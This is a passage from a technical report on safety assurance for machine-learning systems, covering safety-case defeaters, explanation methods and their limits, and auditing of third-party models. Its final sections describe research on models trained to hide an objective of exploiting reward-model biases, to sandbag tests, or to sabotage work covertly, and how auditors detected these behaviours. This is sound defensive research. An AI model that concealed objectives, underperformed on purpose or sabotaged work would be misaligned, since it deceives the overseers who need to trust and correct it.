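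The mechanism is still relevant to trained models, because they are usually scored against labels, some of which are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found an average label error rate of 3.3%. At that rate, a detector that agreed with all 18,000 labels in a test set would have agreed with about 600 wrong ones. An assurer who saw such a score should suspect leakage, or a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes, before believing that the detector is perfect.

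### Putting the counter-arguments in the safety case

A shared assumption is easy to miss when a safety case gives only reasons to believe its claims. Assurance 2.0, an approach by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also requires a search for reasons to doubt those claims. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses a case by its logic, the probability of its claims, how well it withstands counter-arguments and the risks that remain.

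A recorded counter-argument is called a defeater. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, describe two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a video in which the detector misses a stop sign covered in snow. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that the supplier took every image between March and September.

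Their template for a learned sensor has one branch for real and simulated trials and another for development. In a stop-sign case built this way, the filming dates would undercut both branches, since the training and test images came from the same supplier. If the team records this defeater against each piece of evidence it affects, a reviewer can see that the branches are less independent than they look. The team might respond by filming British roads in winter and testing the detector on the new images, or by limiting the claim to the months already filmed. In both cases, the reason for the change stays on record.

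SCSC's notation for drawing safety cases has a dialectic extension with the same purpose. It lets a reviewer attach a challenge to a part of the argument, so the diagram shows objections as well as support.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes an approach that requires a separate argument for confidence in each piece of context, each piece of evidence and each inference in a safety case. A reviewer looking for objections to the stop-sign detector's safety case could therefore ask whether the stated road conditions match the real ones, whether the labels are right, and why a given record is a reason to expect good behaviour.

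Evidence about the development process most often falls short because it doesn't support an inference about how the model will behave. If the team divided the images by sign before making altered copies, that is a reason to trust the test score, because it rules out one form of leakage between the training and test data. The team's certified quality system is much weaker evidence of how the detector will behave, even if the claim of certification is equally true.

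Several researchers have tried to quantify the remaining doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a method that accounts for how far the claims depend on each other. In the 2021 templates, such calculations are a research topic, and people are expected in many cases to simply judge when a doubt no longer matters.

That judgement can be poor, and a list of counter-arguments can also become paperwork if the team records only objections it can easily answer. On the Nimrod, a reviewer might have written that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe, and the team might have replied that the aircraft had flown for 30 years. Recording this exchange would not have improved the reply, but it would have given other people a specific weak answer to challenge. It matters who those people are, because the Nimrod team already had an independent adviser. Bloomfield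 and colleagues held two workshops to find defeaters in their own templates, and invited outside specialists in autonomous systems from the United States and Germany.

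## What can explanation methods add to a safety case?

Explanation methods are meant to show what a model relies on, which an assurer will want to know when looking for reasons to doubt it. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one misread sign, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Either is useful as evidence only to the degree that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, and an explanation can look convincing without being faithful.

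### Five kinds of explanation

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) surveys the main explanation methods and matches them to stages of development. The table describes the five kinds that matter most here, using the example of an invented model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Kind | What it provides | Safety question |
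|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A short set of rules or weights that is itself the model | Would a specialist accept these rules? |
| Feature attribution | A score for each input, often drawn as a heat map on the image | Does the model seem to use the lungs or the hospital's printed marker? |
| Influential training examples | The training images that did most to raise or lower the error on one case | Did wrong labels or unsuitable patients contribute to this error? |
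| Counterfactual | A similar input that gets a different output | How little has to change to reverse the output? |
| Prototypes | Typical examples of each class | What do the data mostly contain, and which patients are missing? |

Logistic regression, a common interpretable model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, so a reader can see what each input contributes. Jia and colleagues warn that even such a model becomes hard to interpret with too many inputs. The other four kinds of explanation can accompany a model that people can't interpret. Prototypes and influential examples may both be training images, but prototypes are typical images, which can have little influence on the model, while a very unusual image can have a lot.

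A safety case must also show that an explanation suits its purpose. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) divides this into three claims: the method is right, the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and they can understand its format. Its example is a DeepMind system for eye disease, in which one neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians normally work in the same two steps, so they can compare the map with the scan. The map is faithful in a limited but useful sense, because it is exactly what the second network receives. But it does not show how either network works, and the second could still produce a wrong diagnosis from a correct map.

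### Tracing an error to training examples

When a model gets a case wrong, its developers may want to know which training examples contributed. They could remove one example, retrain the model, see whether the error shrinks, and repeat this for every example. That is impractical for a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. If θ̂ stands for the trained weights and L for the loss, the influence of a training example z on a test case is

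I(z, test) = −∇L(test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that weight increased.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one example into a shift of the weights. The same pull moves the weights further where the loss is nearly flat.
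- The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
- ∇L(test, θ̂)ᵀ converts the shift of the weights into a change in the loss on the test case. The ᵀ means that matching entries are multiplied and added up.

If I is positive, giving z more weight would increase the loss on the test case, so z is harmful to that prediction. If I is negative, z is helpful. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), removing z from a set of n examples should change the test loss by about −I/n.

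An invented model with a single weight shows the arithmetic. It predicts the same number of days on a ventilator, θ, for every patient, and its loss is (θ − y)², where y is the true number. The 100 training patients needed 5 days on average, so training gives θ̂ = 5. One of them needed 11 days, and a test patient needed 4. The gradient is 2(θ̂ − y), which is −12 for the 11-day patient and 2 for the test patient, and H is 2. The influence is therefore

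−2 × ½ × (−12) = 12.

The 11-day patient makes this prediction worse, and removing that patient should change the test loss by −12/100 = −0.12. Retraining without the patient gives θ̂ ≈ 4.94 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.882, close to the predicted 0.88. With only five training patients, the formula would predict a fall of 2.4, which is impossible because the loss starts at 1 and cannot go below zero. The formula assumes a small change, so it becomes less reliable when developers remove a large share of the data.

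For a neural network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so practical software approximates it. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of such scores depends on how the developers trained the model. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), adding noise to the training data or removing a few examples can significantly alter the ranking. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found examples that greatly change the spread of outputs across training runs with different random seeds, without necessarily changing the average. They also derive influence functions without the older assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped, which helps explain why the method works on neural networks at all.

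These weaknesses matter less when people use the scores only to choose what to inspect next. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews how such scores are used to find mislabelled examples. If a high score leads a reviewer to a correctly labelled image, the reviewer wastes a minute's work.

### A model for taking patients off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues tried several explanation methods on a model for intensive care. The model uses 25 items from a patient's record to predict whether the patient will be ready within the next hour for extubation, the removal of a tube that connects the windpipe to a ventilator. If staff remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction is timely. The study demonstrates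 a method, and no hospital had used the model in care.

Part of the resulting safety argument looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Test scores for six algorithms |
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influence scores for one test patient |
| The model's output has a valid clinical association | Attribution scores, compared with medical literature and clinicians' opinions |
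| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient |

A convolutional neural network had the highest AUC, at 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Jia and colleagues chose the network for its performance and added explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

They then had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that staff had to reinsert the tube within 48 hours. Staff may have removed the tube too early in some of these patients, so their records could teach the model to recommend early removal. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and overall accuracy differed only slightly. They picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted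 that the patient was ready to come off it.

Influence scores for this patient identified the 15 most helpful and 15 most harmful training examples. Three of the harmful ones were failed extubations. Among the failed extubations with the largest scores, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded all failed extubations and kept the first network.

The medical reason for the exclusion is sound, since "ready" is a doubtful label for someone who soon needed the tube again. The influence scores support the exclusion less than they seem to. Three out of 15 is a high proportion only if failures make up much less than a fifth of the training data. The researchers also chose a patient on whom the network trained without failures was right, and there may be others on whom it was wrong. Counting how often each network was right when the two disagreed would test the exclusion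 directly. The patients excluded from training must still appear in the verification data, because a hospital cannot tell in advance whose extubation will fail.

For the clinical claim, the researchers used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each patient with a reference, in this case an artificial patient with the lowest value in the dataset for every input. Averaged over all patients, the five highest scores went to the sedation scale, the oxygen fraction in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. These scores agreed with what clinicians expected and with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

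That agreement could have another explanation, because sedation and ventilator mode partly reflect what staff have already decided. If staff reduce sedation and change the mode because they plan to remove the tube, the network may score well by detecting their plan. Using antibiotics as an input caused the same problem in Epic's first sepsis model. A network that had learned to follow the staff would also agree with their checklist, so the comparison cannot show whether this network has done so. Testing it on records from before staff began to prepare for extubation could.

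The counterfactuals were for a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A search program produced three altered versions of her record, which changed five, nine and five of the 25 inputs and scored 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. All three lowered one pressure setting, changed the ventilator mode and recorded a successful trial of breathing without help. Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction is robust for this patient because at least five inputs had to change. They add that one case is not enough to show that the model is robust, and mark the claim as needing further development.

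Even for this patient, finding a change of five inputs that reverses the output does not prove that changing two would have been insufficient, because the program may have missed a smaller change. The developers could check small changes exhaustively. There are 300 ways to choose two inputs out of 25, so trying ten values for each input in every pair takes 30,000 runs of the model. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change within stated limits alters the output, would give a stronger result where feasible.

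A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the patient. It shows that the network would give a lower score to a record with a lower pressure setting, but not that lowering the pressure would make this woman ready to breathe alone. Jia and colleagues therefore offer the examples as prompts for a clinician's own judgement, and they say that the evidence as a whole would not justify putting the model into use.

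### Does the explanation depend on the model?

The attribution scores in the ventilator study looked medically sensible, but an explanation can look sensible without reflecting what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. That network could memorise its training images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. A heat map that stays the same after either change cannot be showing what the original network learned.

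Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the model's weights. GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, changed as they should. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. An edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, produced images much like some of the heat maps. Someone judging by eye could therefore have accepted a map that showed little more than the object's outline.

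*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. An assurer should therefore ask for the test to be run on the actual model and task, instead of relying on a published list of methods that pass. Passing also doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

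### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

A model that relies on a hospital's marker instead of the lungs can pass ordinary tests, so finding such shortcuts is one of the most attractive uses of explanations for a safety case. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use by deliberately building shortcuts into models. In one experiment, models estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of all the children in the youngest group, "pre-puberty". Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to other images changed its answer to the class paired with that signal in training more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less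 than 10% of the time.

Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps from the plain gradient had an average similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, but maps from a sound model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have told whether the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

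A reviewer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one, where heat maps cannot highlight it. The maps for defective and sound models differed somewhat on such images, but a reviewer normally has no sound model for comparison, and the difference would not identify the cause.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had no warning about shortcuts gave defective models a median of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three explanation methods, so the explanations raised doubts but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who knew about the possible shortcut, only those using a concept method clearly rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. A concept method measures how strongly the output depends on something the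 user names in advance, such as stripes.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluated explanations with a different measure and concluded, more hopefully, that some may detect unknown shortcuts. Later work has tried to make the search systematic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most reviewers inspect heat maps one at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. It proposes an automated audit that identifies suspect regions across a dataset. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an older method, SpRAy, which groups the heat maps of many images. If one group consistently highlights the bottom corner, a reviewer can look at what is printed there. Such searches reduce the need to know the shortcut beforehand, but a person still has to decide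 whether the region is legitimately connected with the disease.

### Why the same score can mean opposite things

Some limits of attribution are mathematical, so better software cannot remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it handles each function separately when the model is a sum of functions of individual features. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players.

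A model with one input shows what goes wrong. Suppose the output is 0.2 at the baseline input of 0 and 0.8 at the patient's input of 5. Completeness requires the input's score to be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the output does in between. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 to 5 and keeps rising. In model B, it climbs to 1.0 at an input of 4, then falls, passing through 0.8 at 5. The score is +0.6 in both models, yet a slightly higher input would raise the output of A and lower that of B. A third model could have an output of 0.2 at both 0 and 5, which would give its input a score of zero, even if the output changed steeply around 5.

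Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any input to a flexible enough model, including ordinary neural networks of reasonable size. Suppose somebody uses the scores to decide whether the output is rising or falling near the patient's value. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, that this person answers "falling", and the specificity the lowest probability, over all rising models, of answering "rising". Then

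specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise falling models at least 90% of the time, its guaranteed rate of recognising rising ones can't exceed 10%. Ignoring the scores and answering "falling" at random nine times out of ten does just as well.

The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models a network could represent, so a particular trained model might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the explanation methods' scores with how the network's output changed when they varied one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

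The near-zero scores for age and gender in the ventilator study are therefore weak evidence that the network ignores them. DeepLIFT scores also add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, so they can hide a dependence in the same way. A developer could switch the recorded gender in every patient's record and count how many predictions change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests of this kind. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change with the input, which developers of a real network may struggle to establish.

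Correlated inputs cause another problem for explanations that rank inputs. Suppose two airway pressures nearly always rise and fall together. One trained network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A faithful ranking then puts a different pressure first for each network, so a ranking that stays stable across both must be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two pressures unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves the general result that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. A team that retrains its model should therefore expect the order of the pressures to change, even if the model's accuracy does not.

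### Measuring faithfulness

A developer might respond by reporting a faithfulness score for each explanation, but measures of faithfulness can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One of them, sufficiency, measures whether the output stays the same when the model receives only the parts of the input that the explanation names. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the output falls when those parts are deleted.

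Suppose a pneumonia model gives a score of 0.9 if it detects either a shadow on the lung or the hospital's marker, and an X-ray contains both. An explanation names only the shadow. Keeping only the shadow leaves the score at 0.9, so the explanation gets a perfect result for sufficiency. Deleting the shadow also leaves the score at 0.9, because the marker is still there, so the explanation gets the worst result for comprehensiveness. An assurer worried about shortcuts needs to measure comprehensiveness, because an explanation can get a perfect result for sufficiency while omitting the marker.

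Shanklin and colleagues argue that developers have to justify their choice of measure for evaluating an explanation by what the explanation is for. In a safety case, that means starting from the claim the explanation is meant to support. Some measures also automatically favour certain methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Complete methods always pass because their scores are defined to add up this way, even if they reveal little about what would happen if an input changed.

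Deleting part of an image creates another problem, because an X-ray with a grey rectangle over one lung is unlike anything in the training data. The model may react more to the unfamiliar image than to the missing lung. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore considers an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changes to the input and training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way.

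Recent measurements give little reason to trust the sign of an attribution score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined a model's internal workings and compared SHAP's scores for 116 features with the effects of altering them directly. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28, but showed no significant relation to whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

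### Using a readable model instead

If explanations of opaque models are hard to trust, developers could use models that need none. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that they should do this for high-stakes decisions. According to Jia and colleagues, she argued that an explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary.

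This is a strong objection to methods that imitate an opaque model with a simpler one. The explanation is false wherever the two models disagree, and if they always agree, the simpler model could replace the opaque one. The objection is weaker against more limited explanations. A counterfactual only identifies two records for which the model gives different outputs, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on both.

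The usual reply to Rudin is that opaque models are more accurate, and the ventilator study seems to support this. In pairs of patients where only one is ready for extubation, the network ranks the two in the wrong order about 8% of the time and logistic regression about 17%. If that difference persisted in clinical use, choosing the readable model would lead to more mistimed extubations.

However, the comparison does not show that accuracy requires opacity. It included only two interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree. It did not include a generalised additive model, which Jia and colleagues also list as interpretable. Such a model fits a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so it can represent an input that is dangerous when either too high or too low, and a reader can still inspect every curve. A simpler neural network was just as hard to read as the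 better one but reached only 0.784, below logistic regression. The better network's lead could also come partly from detecting staff's plans more accurately, which would be of little use to a hospital. With logistic regression, a reviewer could see a large weight on the breathing trial and ask about it straight away.

Jia and colleagues would prefer the interpretable model when it performs similarly to the opaque one, and otherwise want the safety case to record the reasons for the trade-off. An assurer can reasonably also ask for the score of the best interpretable model the team could build, on the same verification data, and for an account of the cases that only the opaque model gets right. A good interpretable model may well exist for blood pressures and drug doses. This is much less likely for camera images, because no short set of rules about individual pixels describes a pedestrian.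 For images, a more realistic aim is a system like the one for eye disease, which has a step that people can check.

A model can also be wrong even when reviewers can read it. If the US health-cost software had been a logistic regression, it would still have predicted cost instead of need. Reading the model helps only if the reviewer also questions its target and its data.

### Which claims can rest on an explanation?

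Explanations are better at showing that a model has a fault than that it has none. If changing only the hospital's marker on an X-ray reverses the output, that single example proves that the model depends on the marker. In Assurance 2.0, this is a defeater for the claim that the model relies on signs of disease. *RoentMod* (2025) applies the idea with an image generator that makes realistic changes to chest X-rays, so that developers can look for shortcuts. The edit must change only the intended feature, and the paper notes that an earlier generator of this kind produced hallucinations.

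Explanations can also support some positive claims. A readable model's rules show exactly how it reaches its outputs. A verified counterfactual supports a narrow claim about two inputs, and a thorough check of small changes to an input supports a claim about the range it covered. Influence scores can provide process evidence, for instance that the team investigated a known error and had a reason for excluding certain patients. The new model trained without those patients still needs testing.

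Heat maps, attribution scores and influence rankings mostly provide hypotheses about an opaque model, which still need testing. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes a heat map as a measurement that is not an explanation by itself. For example, someone who sees a highlighted corner of an image may suppose that the model relies on a marker there, but researchers rarely test such suppositions. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes entering results from explanation methods in the hazard log, the record of possible dangers and their controls that English health-service suppliers keep. The log is a good place for these hypotheses, provided that somebody has to investigate each one before closing its entry.

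Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, measured how good such leads are for a driving model. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, for example by changing the brightness or adding fog. When the car's planned path moved but the model's written reasoning did not change, SHAP placed the responsible disturbance among its top five factors 53% of the time. In one case, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth, so an investigator who read only the top five factors would have missed the cause.

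Priyadershi and colleagues also compared types of explanation using 19 criteria that they derived from AMLAS and three road-vehicle standards. SHAP's output fully met four. It is a ranked list, so it cannot show the chain from a cause to a dangerous action that some of the criteria require. A causal model, which draws arrows from causes to effects, could in principle meet 16. But the one they fitted to the driving data detected only three of the seven disturbances at their main statistical threshold, whereas comparing disturbed clips with clean ones showed that all seven had an effect. The researchers work for NVIDIA, scored the methods themselves and tested a single driving model, so the exact counts may not hold elsewhere. Their result is still consistent with the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to change the input and see what the model does.

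No current explanation of an opaque model can support the claim that the model uses no shortcuts, because there may be shortcuts in places the explanation method did not cover. Explanations also cannot show that a particular output is true or supply a failure rate, which requires representative tests.

Explanation methods also describe a model without justifying it, as *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out. For example, an attribution might show that a model gives oxygen level more weight than heart rate. The model does so because that weighting improved its results in training, but the developers chose the training data and decided what counted as a good result. Anyone judging whether the weighting is acceptable has to examine the reasons for those decisions.

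## What can be shown about a model that someone else trained?

Dataset records and development logs belong to whoever trained the model, and a product maker often gets its model from somebody else. It may download a pretrained model and adapt it, which gives it the parameters but usually not the training data. Or it may use a general-purpose model, which one organisation trains for many uses and others build into their products. Many product makers access these models over the internet, sending an input and receiving an output, and have neither the parameters nor the training data.

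Suppose a maker of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, wants a general-purpose model to read a doctor's typed order and fill in the drug and the rate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) report in *What's Your Context* that safety-critical systems already contain such models, for example in clinical chat assistants and in software that explains an autonomous car's decisions. They warn that the development of these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which assume a particular context.

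### What the product maker lacks

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS, the six-stage method from York, mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. They expected parts of it to be useful for other kinds of learning, but Imrie and colleagues had to adapt it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A general-purpose model fits the method even less well, because its developer collected the data before anyone planned the pump. The pump maker can work out the safety requirements, test the model against them and check the finished pump, but it cannot set requirements for data the developer has already collected or give reasons for design choices it did not make.

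The missing history also weakens the tests. Under AMLAS, testers should record how they kept the verification data away from the developers. A pump maker that tests on sample orders from a public website cannot show this, because the supplier may have trained the model on them. It can avoid the problem by testing on orders that its own pharmacists write and never publish, unless the supplier trains later versions on its customers' inputs. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update the model outside the product maker's control, so the version in service may no longer be the one the safety case covers.

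A safety case from the supplier might not fill the gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models could write one. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as events that kill tens of thousands of people, and its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on these models. Its example objective is a probability below one in 10 million per year that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths, so a model could meet it and still misread one drug order in 50.

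Public disclosure varies widely between suppliers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on what they publish. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the new edition changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not reflect changes in company behaviour alone. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

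Developers have some good reasons for disclosing little about their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists intellectual property, competition and security, but adds that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Whatever the reason, secrecy makes it harder for outside auditors to judge how the data affect safety. For example, the report cites research in which filtering the training data kept dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats, out of a model. An auditor who knows nothing about a supplier's data cannot check whether the supplier filtered it.

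### An older answer from medical devices

Medical-device engineers faced a similar problem long before large models existed. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. It covers software that somebody developed for general use and not for the device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. The standard permits such software, but depending on how much harm a failure could do, the device maker may have to:

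- state what the device needs the software to do, and how well
- state what hardware and other software it needs in order to run
- record its name, manufacturer and exact version
- review the supplier's list of known faults for any that could create a hazard
- keep the software separate from parts of the device that control risks.

The device maker can do all of this without knowing how the supplier worked. The safety case then needs only a narrow claim about how the device uses the software, not a claim that the software is good in general.

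A general-purpose model fits the definition of SOUP well, but some of the remedies suit it better than others. A fault list is useful for conventional software because a fault usually has a clear trigger. If a library miscalculates dates in leap years, a device maker can check whether its device calculates dates. If a model's supplier reported that the model misreads 1% of typed decimal points, the pump maker still would not know which orders are at risk. Recording the version helps only if the supplier keeps that version available and unchanged. Separation works best because it limits the damage from a wrong output, whatever the cause.

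### What the supplier lets an assurer see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column shows how each applies to the pump.

| Access | What the assurer gets | A check it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any chosen input | Count how many orders the model misreads |
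| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | See whether "5 mg" only narrowly beat "50 mg" |
| White-box | All the weights and intermediate values, and the ability to retrain | Search efficiently for wordings that cause errors |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the supplier's own test results | Look for outdated drug names in the training text |

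Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds of access. An assurer may have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or have all the documents but be unable to run the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. The result depends on which inputs the tester thinks of. Queries also cannot separate the model from any filters the supplier has placed around it, so if a filter blocks the model's worst answers, the tester cannot tell what would happen without it. A developer who knows the test questions could also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

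White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. For a high-definition image, one calculation of the gradient shows how a small change in each of the image's six million numbers would affect the output. An assurer who can only query the model would need more than six million runs to get the same information by changing one number at a time. Better search methods need far fewer runs, but they work from estimates of the gradient.

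*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whereas a design document might describe an earlier version. The two papers are compatible, because evidence can be necessary without being sufficient. However, query results reflect behaviour in service only if the supplier gives assurers the same model, settings and filters that its customers get.

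Suppliers may refuse deeper access because they fear their models will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets assurers run any analysis without letting them copy the weights. They also suggest secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which other audited industries already use.

### An experiment with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested what auditors can find. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not need it, because it had learned that reward models favour chocolate. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model.

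| Team | Access | Found the hidden objective? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | No |

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without the weights and data, and a more skilful or luckier team might have succeeded. The experiment also cannot show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because each successful team had both. The training data were unusually revealing because the researchers had taught the model about the biases with documents that described them. A product maker would rarely find a fault described in a supplier's ordinary training text.

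Later work has built on the experiment more than repeated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model and published it with its datasets so that other researchers can try auditing techniques on it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why contests between human teams are hard to repeat. Auditors cannot investigate the same model again once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. The researchers therefore built AI agents to do the auditing.

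*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* examined models that deliberately perform below their ability in tests. Training them on a single correct demonstration reliably brought out their full performance, while changing the prompt did not. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The pump maker could try this check only if the supplier let it retrain the model.

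Output tests can miss planted behaviour entirely if it appears only in settings that the testers do not reproduce. This might happen with three models that Anthropic trained to sabotage its internal work but to behave normally in most other uses.

### Partial substitutes

Most product makers will not get the access that the three successful teams had, but they can combine other kinds of evidence, each of which supports a different claim.

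| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documents | What the supplier says it did | Whether this is true and complete |
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and software went into the product | Whether those parts are suitable |
| Signed model file | That the file is the one the supplier signed | Whether the model is any good |
| Proof about training data | That particular data produced these weights | Whether the data suit the use |
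| Own fine-tuning and test data | How the adapted model performs in the intended use | Rare failures outside the tests |
| Limits on the model's role | That certain outputs cannot cause certain harms | Wrong outputs within the limits |
| Analysis of internals | How the model handles the cases studied | How it handles other cases |
| Written reasoning | Some of the model's mistakes | Influences the text omits |

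#### Documents, signatures and proofs

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warns that UK national security bodies may lose oversight of design and development when they outsource parts of it. It proposes a standard "system card" on which suppliers describe their system, including its performance and supply chain. The Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* notes that assurance tools written for a single developer leave out data provenance and accountability along the supply chain. As with datasheets for datasets, someone still has to check the suppliers' answers.

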